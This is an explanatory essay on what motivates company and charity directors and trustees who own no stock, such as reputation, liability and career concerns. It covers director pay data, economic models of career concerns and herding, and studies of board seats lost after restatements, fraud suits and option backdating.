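# Reputation, liability and career concerns as incentives for directors without equity

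## Why some directors own no stock, and what else might motivate them

A board of directors has final legal authority over a company or charity. Most directors of large American companies own some of their company's stock, partly because investors want the people who oversee management to gain when the company does well and lose when it does badly. But charity directors cannot hold shares in a charity, and some trustees who choose a company's directors deliberately have no stake in it. Lawyers and economists have looked for other forces that might make such people careful, and they usually name the desire for more board seats and the standing that comes with them, fear of lawsuits, and concern about the next job.

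### Directors, executives and trustees

In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect the board. The board chooses the chief executive, sets their pay and can dismiss them. It also approves the company's largest decisions. The chief executive hires and manages everyone else. Executives work for the company full time, whereas outside directors are board members whom the company does not employ. They usually have a career elsewhere or are retired, and most of what they know about the company comes from the managers they oversee. An outside director counts as independent if she also has no other material tie to the company, such as a consulting contract or a relative in top management. In *Remuneration, Retention, and Reputation Incentives for Outside Directors*, Yermack (2002) estimated that a conscientious outside director may spend about 250 hours a year on one company, and that many sit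 on three to five boards.

A trustee here is a member of a trust that can appoint some or all of a company's directors, and she takes no share of the profits. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023) described one such trust, which they helped design as lawyers for the AI company Anthropic. Its trustees elect directors, receive advance notice of certain major actions and can ask for information, but the board runs the company. A director who thinks a plan is dangerous can vote against it, whereas a trustee can question the directors, advise them and eventually replace them. Outsiders will also find it harder to trace a good or bad outcome to a trustee than to a director, which weakens any incentive that works through praise and blame.

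### How companies pay directors

Directors of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, earned an average of $336,352 a year, according to *2025 S&P 500 Director Compensation* (2025), a survey by the executive search firm Spencer Stuart. Cash made up 36 percent of that, stock awards 59 percent, and stock options, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price, 3 percent. Equity is a slightly larger share of pay at the very largest companies. *Director Compensation Is Up, But Not For Leadership Roles*, by Vnuk, White and Jean-Louis, examined the 2026 filings of the 100 largest and found median pay of $342,000. Equity made up 65 percent of the average package, up from 58 percent in their firm's 2015 study. Smaller companies pay less, in a similar mix. Directors across the Russell 3000, a much broader index, receive about $75,000 in cash and $150,000 in stock, according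 to *Board of Director Compensation Practices in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500*.

Most large companies also expect directors to keep a good part of this stock. Vnuk and his colleagues found that 91 percent of the 100 largest set a minimum holding for outside directors. The minimum was most often five times the annual cash retainer, with five years to reach it. Under that rule, a director with a cash retainer of $105,000, which is typical for the S&P 500, would have to hold $525,000 in stock.

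Boards whose directors own little or no stock are fairly recent. *Director Compensation and the Management-Captured Board* (Elson, 1997) describes how nineteenth-century directors were usually large shareholders who served unpaid because their reward was the value of their own stock, though some received a twenty-dollar gold coin at each meeting. As companies grew, ownership spread across many small holders and managers began to choose the directors. These new directors owned little stock, so companies paid them, at first in cash and by the 1980s also with pensions, insurance and, for a few, consulting contracts. Elson argued that a director who owed her seat to management, and whose income didn't depend on results, had little reason to challenge anyone. He wanted companies to pay outside directors mainly in stock that they could not sell while they served.

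A commission of the National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), which included Elson, recommended much the same in June 1995. It called for paying directors mainly in stock, setting targets for how much they should own, and ending their pensions. In *Best practices in director pay*, an account of the commission's work, Davis observed that companies had long described director pay as a way to attract and retain people, but rarely as a way to motivate them.

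Companies were already moving toward paying directors in equity. Yermack followed 734 outside directors who joined Fortune 500 boards between 1994 and 1996, and found that stock and options made up 62 percent of their annual retainers. Options alone made up 40 percent, up from 10 percent in a sample from 1984 to 1991. The median director in the newer group held $21,000 of the company's stock at the start and $375,000 about five years later.

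All of this assumes that the share price is a good guide to what directors should protect. Shareholders in an ordinary business mostly accept that assumption, but it is a poor fit for a charity or for a company whose mistakes would mainly harm people who own none of its shares.

### Overseers without equity

A charity has no shareholders, so it has no stock to give its directors. American tax law also forbids a tax-exempt public charity from letting its income or assets unreasonably benefit its insiders, including board members and trustees (Emerson, 2009, *The Private Inurement Prohibition, Excess Compensation, Intermediate Sanctions*). The charity may pay a director a reasonable fee for her work, but it may not divide its surplus among the people who control it. The rule also binds the nonprofit board that oversees OpenAI.

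Other overseers hold no equity by design. Anthropic explained why when it published the details of its trust. Shareholders elect directors, can sue them and often pay them in shares, all of which push directors toward the shareholders' financial interests. The company expected AI to cause harm to the general public, who cannot influence a board in these ways, and it wanted some overseers whose wealth did not depend on the share price. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed ahead of a public share sale, describes "financially disinterested trustees" who elect a majority of the board through a class of stock with no economic rights. Having no financial stake gives the trustees less reason to put profit first, but it also removes one of the usual incentives to do the job carefully.

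Northern Europe has much longer experience with overseers of this kind. An industrial foundation is a nonprofit body that owns a controlling stake in a business, usually because the founder left it his shares. Hansmann and Thomsen (2018), in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*, report that such foundations control a quarter of Denmark's 100 largest corporations, including the brewer Carlsberg and the drug company Novo Nordisk. Foundation directors receive a fixed annual fee and no options, and they rarely if ever own shares in the company. Where the company is listed, they earn about a third of what directors of listed companies earn. Most foundation boards choose their own successors, and nobody outside can vote them out. Foundations or similar trusts also control companies elsewhere, including Patagonia, Hershey, Tata and Robert Bosch (Thomsen, 2026).

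### What might take the place of a stake

Researchers have studied seats on other boards more than any other substitute for stock. The economists Eugene Fama and Michael Jensen conjectured in 1983 that outside directors use their seats to show that they are expert monitors, and that the market for directors values them less when oversight fails. Yermack estimated that one additional seat was worth around a million dollars over a new director's expected tenure, at the pay of the time. Many outside directors value prestige, contacts and learning above the money, according to Chicago Booth's *The Ramifications of Restatements*, an account of research by the accounting scholar Suraj Srinivasan. *Reputation Incentives of Independent Directors* (2013), by Ronald Masulis and Shawn Mobbs, cites a 2012 survey in which corporate directors ranked reputation as their top non-financial worry. A charity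 director who will never seek a corporate seat may still care what donors and colleagues think of her.

Personal liability means that a director may have to pay damages or a settlement out of her own funds if shareholders or regulators sue her. Charter provisions, reimbursement by the company and insurance absorb most of the cost, but a lawsuit still takes time and attracts publicity. In *Introduction to the 2006 Edition Director Compensation* (2006), NACD staff told boards to weigh liability risk and reputational risk when setting directors' pay, so at least some of the people who negotiate these fees treat both as real burdens.

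Career concerns, the economists' term for concern about future jobs, depend on how much of a career a person has left. A 45-year-old executive who sits on another company's board has two decades left in which to impress possible employers, but many directors do not. Spencer Stuart's *2026 S&P 500 New Director Snapshot* (2026) reports that 54 percent of new directors are retired and that the average age of sitting independent directors is 63.8. The prospect of board seats lasts to a later age than that of other jobs. In Yermack's sample, directors in their sixties left their boards no more often than those in their forties, and departures rose to about 20 percent a year only from the age of 70.

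Yermack also compared the strength of some of these incentives with that of pay. Outside directors left their boards at a rate of 4.6 percent a year. When a company's stock trailed the market by one standard deviation, roughly an ordinary bad year, a director became almost one-fifth more likely to leave. Two years of beating the market by the same amount brought a director an expected 0.2 additional board seats. Pay was a much stronger incentive than either. In the published version, *Remuneration, Retention, and Reputation Incentives for Outside Directors* (2004), he estimated that pay, the risk of replacement and other board seats were together worth about 11 cents to a director for every $1,000 rise in the company's value, or $285,000 for a typical change in that value.

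Most of the variation in pay came from changes in the value of stock and options, so a director without them would have lacked the largest part of this incentive. But the figures are averages over mostly ordinary years. Departures were unusually frequent mainly in the worst-performing tenth of companies, and reputation may matter more in a disaster than in a merely poor year.

Directors may also have motives that don't depend on reward or punishment by others, such as belief in the organization's mission, pride in doing a job properly, or concern for the people a bad decision would hurt. The legal scholar Lynn Stout argued in *On the Proper Motives of Corporate Directors* that company boards already rely on such motives. Directors often hold small stakes and the law shields them when a business fails, so self-interest alone doesn't adequately explain why anyone expects them to work hard.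 She drew on four decades of experimental games in which strangers often behaved unselfishly, with the frequency depending on conditions that researchers could identify. Laboratory games differ greatly from board work, but if unselfish conduct is predictable, organizations can encourage it through how they select, train and pay their directors.

The astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs expressed a motive of this kind when he joined Anthropic's trust in October 2026, speaking as a grandfather who wanted AI to serve "the long-term benefit of humanity" (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). He may well mean it, but conviction is harder for outsiders to verify than a director's shareholdings or other board seats, because they have to rely mostly on what she says she believes.

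### Penalty and deterrence

Researchers have found it much easier to show that directors suffer a penalty after a failure than to show that the prospect of that penalty changes what they do beforehand. Srinivasan studied companies that corrected their published accounts between 1997 and 2000. Where the correction lowered reported profits, more than half of the outside directors left the board within three years, nearly three times the rate after a purely technical correction. But these departures were not necessarily punishment. Yermack points out that directors may leave a troubled company by choice, to protect their names or to avoid the extra work.

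Suppose a director suspects that managers have inflated the sales figures. The threat of a penalty will push her to speak up only if she expects the truth to come out, expects others to blame her for staying quiet, and minds that blame more than a fight with the chief executive. Fear of blame might instead lead her to resign before the trouble surfaces, or to resist correcting the accounts, since a correction would draw attention to the board. Directors can also be penalized for doing their job well. Yermack notes that they sometimes lose seats because they agreed to sell the company or openly challenged ineffective managers.

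The number of directors who suffer a penalty is a poor measure of how well it deters, because few suffer it whether the threat makes directors behave well or has no effect. Evidence of deterrence has to come from comparing the conduct of directors who have more to lose with that of directors who have less. In slides on his work with Mobbs, Masulis remarked that many studies assumed reputation mattered to directors but none had examined its direct effects. He and Mobbs looked for those effects in how directors divide their effort between more and less prestigious boards.

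Most of this research concerns directors of listed companies, who usually own some stock. When such a company fails, a director's shares lose value and her reputation suffers at the same time, so a researcher who finds that she was careful cannot easily tell which loss she feared. Any conclusion about directors without equity is therefore an inference, and it could overstate or understate the effect of reputation. Fama and Jensen thought that a director's reputation was most credible as a signal when her direct pay was small, so reputation may work better as an incentive for directors on modest fees. But someone who joins a charity's board with no interest in corporate seats has little to lose in the market for corporate directors that these studies describe.

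The Danish foundations come closer to a direct test. Hansmann and Thomsen summarize earlier studies which found that foundation-owned companies were on average about as profitable as comparable companies with ordinary owners, even though the people in control had almost no material stake. They then compared 110 foundation-owned companies with one another and found that companies did better where the foundation's structure led its directors to see decisions much as an owner would. They suggest that such directors come to identify with their role as stand-ins for the founder, although their data could not clearly distinguish this from the possibility that management simply has less influence over such boards. They measured business success, whereas a trustee with a public purpose may have to make a company forgo profit.

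## Economic models of reputation and career concerns

The idea that reputation can discipline people who do not own the organizations they run comes from labor economics. Future employers infer a manager's talent from her results and pay her accordingly. Fama (1980), in *Agency Problems and the Theory of the Firm*, argued that this gives managers a stake in a company's success even when their current pay is fixed. Later economists worked out how strong this incentive is and found several situations in which it leads people to hide what they know or to please the wrong audience.

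### The market for directors

Fama thought that shareholders make poor supervisors because they spread their money across many companies to reduce risk, so few have much reason to watch any one company closely. Managers have more reason to watch each other, because outsiders judge each of them partly by how the whole company performs. The danger was that the top managers, once they controlled the board, would stop competing with each other and enrich themselves at the shareholders' expense. Fama saw outside directors as "professional referees" who would make this less likely, and he expected other companies to value them by how well they had refereed. He compared them to outside auditors, whose business also depends on a reputation for resisting pressure.

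In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, Fama and Jensen (1983) made the argument more specific. They expected an organization to have some people propose plans and carry them out, and others, with a board at the top, approve the plans and check the results, where the people running it bear little of the financial consequences. Their conjecture that directors use board seats to advertise their skill depended on the fact that most outside directors at the time were senior managers elsewhere, whose earning power in those jobs was worth far more to them than a director's fee. A small fee made the signal credible only if that earning power also fell sharply when oversight failed so badly that an outsider had to take over the company.

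Reputation can discipline directors only if outsiders notice a failure and work out which directors were to blame, and if the people who fill board seats want directors who monitor well. Everyone can see a hostile takeover, but it does not show which directors failed to monitor. Fama set out similar conditions for managers. Employers must be unsure of a manager's talent, they must use the evidence about it sensibly, and the resulting change in her future pay must be large enough to outweigh what she gains by slacking. He admitted that the last condition, put so generally, "amounts to assuming the desired result", and then looked for specific cases in which it holds.

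For charities, Fama and Jensen relied instead on directors' own gifts. Nobody can buy a charity to throw out a bad board, and no owners can vote the directors out, so donors would have little protection if insiders ran the board with experts they had picked themselves. Fama and Jensen observed that nonprofit directors are generally substantial donors who serve without pay. They argued that continuing gifts of money or time show other donors that the directors take the job seriously. These gifts thus serve some of the same purpose as stock in a company, and a trustee who has no ownership stake and makes no such gifts doesn't give donors that assurance.

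### Holmström's two-period model

Bengt Holmström's *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999), which first circulated in 1982, turned Fama's argument into a model from which one can calculate the strength of the incentive. In its simplest form, a person works for two periods, and her output in each is

output = ability + effort + noise

Noise covers luck and everything else outside her control. Nobody, including her, knows her ability, but everyone knows the average and the spread of ability among people like her. Employers see her output but not how much of it comes from ability, effort or noise. They compete for her, so in the second period they pay her exactly what they expect her to produce. No later job depends on her second-period output, so she makes no effort in that period, and her pay equals her expected ability.

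To estimate that ability, employers compare her first-period output with what an average person would have produced with the effort they expect. They credit part of any surprise to ability and put the rest down to luck. If ability and noise both follow normal distributions, the part they credit to ability is

weight = variance of ability ÷ (variance of ability + variance of noise)

One more unit of effort raises output by one unit, and this raises her pay in the next period by the weight. She values a dollar of future pay at somewhat less than a dollar today, and the discount factor measures how much less. She therefore works harder until the cost of a little more effort equals what it brings her:

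marginal cost of effort = discount factor × weight

Suppose the variance of ability is 1, the variance of noise is 4 and the discount factor is 0.9. The weight is then 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 0.2, and the incentive is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. Someone who kept all her output would have an incentive of 1, so career concerns in this example motivate a person about as much as an 18 percent share of her output would.

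In career concerns models, employers know how much effort to expect from a manager and subtract its effect from her output before judging her ability. Working as hard as expected therefore doesn't make her look more able. But if she slacked, employers would mistake her low output for low ability, so she has to put in the effort they already assume.

These numbers are useful for comparing situations, but much less useful for measuring the incentives of real directors. A director's future fees do not rise dollar for dollar with the value she adds to a large company. Yermack's estimate of 11 cents for every $1,000 of company value, which includes pay in stock, is 0.00011 on the same scale.

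### Boards, retirement and long records

If ten directors instead produce a single result together, and outsiders see only that result, it is the sum of ten abilities, ten efforts and the same noise as before. Provided the directors' abilities are independent of one another, the variance of the result is 10 + 4 = 14, and each director's ability accounts for 1 of that. For any one director, the unknown abilities of her nine colleagues act as extra noise. Her weight therefore falls to 1/14 and her incentive to about 0.064, roughly a third of what it was when she worked alone.

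The noise in a real board's results is probably much larger, because a company's profits depend far more on its managers and markets than on its directors. If the variance of noise were 100, even a sole director would have an incentive of only about 0.009. When the failures that matter are rare, a careless board will look just like a careful one in most years.

The incentive also weakens as retirement approaches. In the earlier example of the person who works alone, suppose that her ability drifts a little each year, just enough to keep employers as unsure of it as they were at the start. With the numbers above, the drift has a variance of 0.2 a year. A surprise in this year's output then changes her pay by 0.2 of its size next year, 0.16 the year after and 0.128 the year after that, as employers give more weight to newer results. The incentive for each length of career is the sum of these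 changes, discounted by a factor of 0.9 a year.

| Years of paid work still to come | Incentive this year |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 1 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.62 |
| No end in sight | 0.64 |

If she did not discount the future, the figure for an endless career would be exactly 1. Fama had found such a case, in which a manager eventually pays in full for every shortfall through lower wages. Holmström showed that discounting weakens the incentive. *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrected some errors in Holmström's mathematics and found that the results stayed qualitatively the same.

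Fama recognized that people close to retirement would avoid part of the penalty for poor performance. He also pointed out that reputation can be too strong an incentive. A young economist may gain or lose more from the quality of one article than the article is worth to its publisher, and a young executive on her first outside board might be in the same position.

A long record also weakens the incentive if ability stays much the same over a career. After employers have seen twenty years of results as noisy as those in the example, they give the next result a weight of only 1/25. With one more year of pay to come, the incentive is 0.036. In this model, a director who has retired from her main career has a weaker incentive than a 45-year-old because employers already know more about her ability and she has fewer years left to benefit from a better reputation.

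The models so far assume that more effort always produces a better result for the employer. But directors spend much of their time choosing between courses of action, and the one that makes a director look able may not be the best for the organization. Holmström concluded that career motives can help or harm the firm, depending on how closely a person's gains in reputation match the firm's financial gains.

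### Copying the first speaker

John Maynard Keynes observed in 1936 that failing conventionally is better for one's reputation than succeeding unconventionally. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed how this can hold even when everyone is rational. In their model, two managers decide one after the other whether to make an investment. Some managers are able and have useful information, while others have only noise, and no manager knows which kind she is. Both care only about how able they look once the result is known.

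The crucial assumption is that able managers tend to see the same evidence, while less able managers make unrelated errors. Agreement between two managers therefore suggests that both are able, and disagreement suggests at least one is not. A manager who goes along with a bad decision can also share the blame, because able managers might all have made the same mistake.

*Reputational Herding* (Moreno de Barreda, 2011) sets out a simple version of the model that makes the temptation to copy easy to quantify. Suppose that half of all managers are able and that their information is right 80 percent of the time, while the others' information is right only half the time. Two able managers always receive the same information, and good and bad investments are equally common. The first manager turns an investment down, but the second has information in its favor. If observers expect her to act on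 her information, they will on average put the chance that she is able at 33 percent if she invests and 56 percent if she copies the first manager. She therefore copies, and since observers can work this out, they learn nothing from her choice.

If able managers' information were independent, both choices would leave her at 45 percent in this example, and she would have no reason to copy. Scharfstein and Stein concluded that such herding requires correlated information. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that this conclusion depended on a special assumption, which in the example means that good and bad investments are equally common. If good investments are somewhat more common and the first manager invests, a second manager with unfavorable information will still think that the investment is probably good. Turning it down would probably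 make her look wrong, so she invests, even though her information is independent of the first manager's. As more managers decide in turn, herding eventually becomes certain.

A board in which the chair speaks first has the same structure. Directors who speak later and care about looking able may keep their doubts to themselves, so a unanimous vote may reflect the judgment of one or two people.

Directors may also copy one another because other people's choices contain information, which Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, distinguish from copying for the sake of reputation. In their example, each investor sees a private signal of whether an investment is good, along with the choices of everyone before her. Once investors outnumber refusers by two, it makes sense for the next person to invest whatever her own signal shows, and nobody after her adds any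 information. When each signal is right 55 percent of the time, the group settles on the wrong choice 43 percent of the time. Nobody in this example cares about reputation, so asking every director for a written opinion before the discussion would help, but removing career concerns would not.

*Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* presents a model in which people with strong reputations herd less, because they trust their own information more and a bad outcome harms them less. If the model is right, an eminent trustee has less to gain from effort, as in Holmström's model, but is freer to disagree.

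### Visible votes and hidden results

Andrea Prat's *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005) showed that directors' incentives can weaken when outsiders see more of what they do. He distinguished information about the results of a decision from information about the decision itself. When observers can see the decision, a person who wants to look able may ignore what she knows and do what an able person would most likely have done.

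Suppose that two thirds of the plans that come before a board are safe. Half of all directors are able and can always tell a safe plan from a dangerous one, while the rest have hunches no better than a coin toss. As before, no director knows which kind she is. Able directors approve two thirds of plans, and the others, if they follow their hunches, approve half. Anyone who sees only the vote will put the chance that a director is able at 57 percent if she approved and 40 percent if she objected. A director whose evidence points to danger would be right to object 60 percent of the time, yet she will look more able if she approves.

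If outsiders could see whether she had been right, the temptation would disappear in this example. A correct vote would raise the chance that she is an able director to 67 percent and a wrong one would lower it to zero, so she would do best to follow her evidence. Conformity arises when one choice makes a director look more able before anyone knows the outcome, and it is less of a problem when observers also learn about outcomes. Publishing votes is therefore riskiest when it will take years to find out whether a plan was safe. In Prat's model, conformity makes decisions worse and also makes it harder to find out who is able.

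### How honest people can lose by looking honest

In Prat's model, directors too often choose the option that usually turns out to be right. Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki's *Bad Reputation* (2003) describes people who avoid a correct choice because dishonest people make it too often.

Their example is a car mechanic. Half of the cars that come to him need a new engine and half need only a tune-up. A good mechanic wants to do the right repair, but a bad one always replaces the engine. Drivers can see his past repairs but not whether the cars needed them. Suppose a driver gains 1 from the right repair and loses 3 from the wrong one. If the good mechanic is honest, a driver gains on average from hiring a mechanic as long as the chance that he is bad is below one half.

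Suppose drivers think there is a 40 percent chance that this mechanic is bad. If he honestly replaces an engine, the chance rises to 57 percent and nobody will hire him again. A tune-up would prove that he is good, because bad mechanics never do one. If he cares enough about future business, he will do a tune-up even on a car that needs an engine. Drivers can foresee this, so they will not hire him at 40 percent, or at anything above one third, where an honest engine replacement would raise the chance past the original limit of one half. One third is now the limit, and the same reasoning lowers it to one fifth, then to one ninth, and so on toward zero. A good mechanic who is patient enough ends up with almost no business, although both he and the drivers would gain from honest repairs.

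The trap arises only if drivers can see what the mechanic did but not whether it was right, if they can stop hiring him and so end his chance to prove himself, and if each driver cares only about her own car. Ely and Välimäki found that it need not arise with a single long-term customer, who has a reason to keep hiring the mechanic to learn about him.

The closest parallel on a board is a director who votes with management. A director controlled by management will always do so. An independent director often will too, because management is often right, but if outsiders cannot judge a plan's merits, she may oppose a sound one merely to show her independence. She has less reason to do this if the people who might reappoint her know the business well and have followed her work for years.

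### Pleasing the people who fill the seats

The people who choose directors may not want good monitors, even when everyone knows who they are. Vincent Warther's *Board Effectiveness and Board Dissent* (1998) examined boards on which management can remove a director who opposes it and loses. Each director has some private evidence about whether the chief executive should go, but needs other directors' votes to remove him. If a director's loss from being removed would be three times her gain from removing the chief executive, she will vote against him only when she thinks the chance of success is above 75 percent.

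Each director may therefore stay quiet until the evidence is so bad that she expects the others to have seen it too. Such a board looks passive in ordinary years but can still dismiss the chief executive in a crisis, though often later than the directors' combined evidence would justify. The model assumes that management has power over who stays on the board, so it applies less where shareholders or outside trustees decide this.

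Levit and Malenko (2014), in *The Labor Market for Directors and Externalities in Corporate Governance*, modeled directors who also want seats at other companies. These directors can have a reputation for being friendly to shareholders or to management. In the model, the directors of each of two companies vote on whether to move control from management to shareholders. Directors differ in which side they want in control, and outsiders see who ends up in control but not how each director voted. If a seat then falls vacant, the side that controls that company fills it with someone who seems friendly to that side.

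A director who wants a seat at another company therefore has to guess who will control that company. If she thinks shareholders are more likely than not to control it, she expects a record of strengthening shareholders' power to help her, and otherwise she expects it to hurt her. Her own vote also affects who will choose new directors at her company, and so which reputation helps directors elsewhere who want a seat there. Good or weak oversight at one company thus encourages the same at the other.

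When directors care enough about winning more seats, a pattern that favors shareholders and one that favors management can each sustain itself. Levit and Malenko give a numerical example with nine directors on each board. When another seat is worth little, only one pattern is stable, and shareholders have about a 35 percent chance of gaining control in it. When the seat is worth ten times as much, three patterns are possible, two that favor shareholders and one that favors management. Two countries with similar companies and laws could therefore end up with very different boards.

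In Levit and Malenko's model, stronger concern for reputation improves oversight only where shareholders already tend to have control, and makes directors more deferential where managers do. They infer that limiting how many boards a person may join is more likely to help in countries with weak governance, because it reduces the reward for pleasing managers. Greater boardroom transparency has similarly opposite effects in the two settings. Even where shareholders are strong, directors may give them more control than is good for the company, simply to be seen doing so.

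The theory fits the international evidence of Lel and Miller (2015), who found that a reputation for being friendly to shareholders helped directors obtain more board seats in countries that protect investors well. A director's potential gain from good monitoring therefore depends partly on the country where she works.

The logic of Levit and Malenko's model also applies to charity and foundation boards that choose their own successors, if the sitting members prefer people like themselves. A demanding board would then attract candidates with a record of asking hard questions, while a deferential board would favor candidates known for being polite.

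## Board seats lost after fraud, restatements and lawsuits

Fama and Jensen's conjecture implies that directors who oversee a visible failure will later lose board seats, both at that company and elsewhere. Researchers have tested this by choosing failures with clear dates, such as bankruptcies, lawsuits or restatements, and counting the directors' seats before and a few years after. Directors leave boards for many ordinary reasons, so the results depend heavily on which other directors the researchers compared them with.

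### Restatements

The most detailed evidence comes from companies that corrected their published accounts. Srinivasan (2005), in *Consequences of Financial Reporting Failure for Outside Directors*, followed 2,016 outside directors at 409 American companies that announced restatements between 1997 and 2001. At 264 of these companies the restatement lowered reported profits, which suggests that managers had overstated them, and at 69 it raised profits. The other 76 restatements were technical. These companies were applying a new accounting ruling or making some other routine change, and their earlier accounts had not been improper. Srinivasan matched each of the 264 companies that lowered their profits with a company in the same industry that had similar stock returns but had not restated.

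| Companies | Number | Outside directors who left within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Restated profits downward | 264 | 48.1% |
| Matched, no restatement | 264 | 33.1% |
| Restated profits upward | 69 | 27.8% |
| Technical restatement | 76 | 18.6% |

The 48.1 percent is slightly below the "more than half" in Chicago Booth's account of this research, which covered one year fewer.

In the three years before the restatement, 13.5 percent of directors left the companies that had overstated their profits, and departures more than tripled afterward. That departure rate was about 30 percentage points higher than after technical restatements. But companies that overstate their profits are often doing badly, and directors leave struggling companies even when the accounts are sound. A third of directors also left the matched companies, which reduces the difference to 15 points.

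The matched comparison may understate the effect of discovery on departures, however. Srinivasan measured returns over the same three years in which he counted departures, and downward restatements cut share prices by an average of 13 percent in two days. Some directors probably lost their seats because of that fall, which would not have happened if the misstatement had stayed hidden. The effect is therefore plausibly between 15 and 30 percentage points.

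New chief executives explain part of the difference in director departures, because directors often leave when a new chief executive arrives. The chief executive changed at 56 percent of the companies that restated downward and at 27 percent of the matched companies. But in the 51 pairs where both companies had replaced their chief executive, 59 percent of outside directors left the restating companies and 44 percent left the matched ones.

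Seats on other boards are a better test of reputation, because a company in trouble may replace its directors just to show that it is making a fresh start. Outside directors held an average of 1.28 seats at other listed companies before the downward restatements and 0.97 three years later, a loss of about 25 percent. The outside directors of an average restating company together lost 1.51 of their 6.16 other seats, while those of an average matched company lost 0.75 of 6.25. Directors would therefore probably have lost roughly half of those seats even without a restatement. After upward and technical restatements, the number of other seats directors held did not change by a statistically significant amount.

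Srinivasan also compared directors of the same company. Members of the audit committee, which oversees the accounts, were no more likely than their colleagues to leave after a mild restatement, but they were more likely to leave after a severe one. When the misstated period was six quarters longer, audit committee members lost an additional 0.36 seats on other boards, and other directors lost an additional 0.18. Directors of the same company experienced the same fall in the share price and the same change of chief executive, so the difference is fairly good evidence that other boards assign blame. Where companies restated only because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had clarified its rules on when to count revenue, Srinivasan found no sign that audit committee members lost more seats.

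### Bankruptcies and dividend cuts

Directors leave even more often after bankruptcy. Srinivasan reports that Stuart Gilson's *Bankruptcy, Boards, Banks, and Bondholders* (1990) found that only 46 percent of directors remained after a bankruptcy reorganization. Three years later, those who had left held a third fewer seats on other boards. Yermack cites Gilson's estimate that 19.5 percent of outside directors left financially distressed companies each year, about four times the rate in Yermack's own sample of large companies. However, lenders often gain power over a company that cannot pay its debts, and they may want their own people on the board whatever they think of the old directors.

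Steven Kaplan and David Reishus studied a milder failure, cutting the dividend, in *Outside Directorships and Corporate Performance* (1990). According to Yermack, they found that executives of companies that did this became less likely to gain seats on other boards. This shows that other boards consider a candidate's record in her main job. They may not judge outside directors in the same way, because an outside director's contribution is harder to see.

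### Fraud and shareholder lawsuits

The evidence on fraud is more mixed. Srinivasan reports that *Management Turnover and Governance Changes Following the Revelation of Fraud* (1999), by Anup Agrawal, Jeffrey Jaffe and Jonathan Karpoff, found that neither managers nor directors left at an unusual rate after a fraud came to light. Their sample included corporate frauds other than false accounts, and boards may hold directors less responsible for some of these.

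Fich and Shivdasani (2007), in *Financial fraud, director reputation, and shareholder wealth*, studied companies whose shareholders had filed class actions alleging financial fraud. Outside directors left the sued company's board no more often than usual, but the number of seats they held on other boards fell significantly. The drop was larger when the allegations were more serious and when the director had more responsibility for catching fraud.

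The Conference Board's *Corporate Misconduct Can Cost Outside Directors Seats on Other Boards* (2010) describes a similar pattern at 113 companies that faced such suits, in a study covering 1996 to 2005. Three years after the suit, 83.2 percent of outside directors were still on the sued company's board. The 16.8 percent who had left is not much more than the 13 percent expected at Yermack's ordinary departure rate of 4.6 percent a year. The directors' average number of seats on other boards fell by half, from 0.95 to 0.47, but the announcement gives no comparison group. It also reports that 96 percent of directors with exactly one other seat lost it, a rate so far above anything in Srinivasan's data that it needs independent confirmation.

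Directors may be more likely to keep their seats after a lawsuit than after a restatement, because a lawsuit is only an accusation, while a downward restatement is the company's own admission that it overstated its profits. Baum, Bohn and Chakraborty (2016), in *Securities fraud and corporate board turnover*, found that more directors left when a company settled a fraud suit than when a judge dismissed it, and the difference was greatest for outside directors. A study that pools weak and strong suits will therefore understate how often directors leave after a well-founded one.

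Francois Brochet and Srinivasan later assembled a much larger sample of 5,461 independent directors at 805 companies that shareholders sued between 1996 and 2010, and the same number of directors at companies with a similar risk of being sued (CFA Institute, 2014). They paid particular attention to the directors whom plaintiffs named as defendants. Those directors rarely had to pay anything, but shareholders and boards held them accountable more often than their colleagues (The D&O Diary, 2013). Daniel Street's review, *The Consequences of Restatements for Outside Directors* (CLS Blue Sky Blog), adds that the named directors received more negative recommendations from proxy advisers, the firms that tell investors how to vote, and more votes against them.

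Srinivasan read the complaints against the restating companies and found that they named outside directors only if those directors had sold stock while the accounts were wrong. Shareholders who vote against such a director may suspect that she profited from the misstatement, which is a different charge from failing to notice it.

Outside directors fare much better than executives who sit on the same boards. Hoi and Robin (2010), in *Labor market consequences of accounting fraud*, tracked both groups for three years after accusations of accounting fraud at American companies. Executives were more than twice as likely as outside directors to lose their seat on the accused company's board and at least five times as likely to lose a seat elsewhere. This would make sense if other companies blame executives more than the directors who were supposed to check on them. Studies that combine the two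 groups will therefore exaggerate the penalty for poor oversight.

### Backdated stock options

In 2006 and 2007, a scandal over backdated executive stock options let researchers see how precisely shareholders assign blame. A stock option normally lets an executive buy shares at the price on the day the company grants it. A company backdates an option by pretending that it granted it earlier, when the price was lower. If the shares cost $20 a month ago and $30 today, backdating the option by a month gives the executive an immediate paper gain of $10 a share, which the accounts don't show.

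Ertimur, Ferri and Maber, in *Reputation Penalties for Poor Monitoring of Executive Pay*, studied the outside directors of about 180 companies that had announced investigations into backdating. Shareholders withheld votes from these directors at twice the rate for directors elsewhere. The rate was highest for directors who had sat on the compensation committee, which sets executives' pay, during the backdating, often many years earlier. It was lower for those who had joined the committee since then, and lowest for the rest of the board.

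Compensation committee members were also more likely to leave. Ertimur and her colleagues estimated their chance of departure at 17.3 percent, 1.37 times that of their counterparts at companies outside the scandal. Where backdating led to a large restatement, the chance was 29.4 percent, compared with 12.8 percent for comparable directors elsewhere.

The same directors suffered no measurable penalty on other boards. They held as many seats as before, and shareholders there did not withhold more votes from them. RiskMetrics, an influential proxy adviser, never recommended voting against a director at one company because of backdating at another. Ertimur and her colleagues therefore doubted that the penalties were large enough to affect how directors oversee pay.

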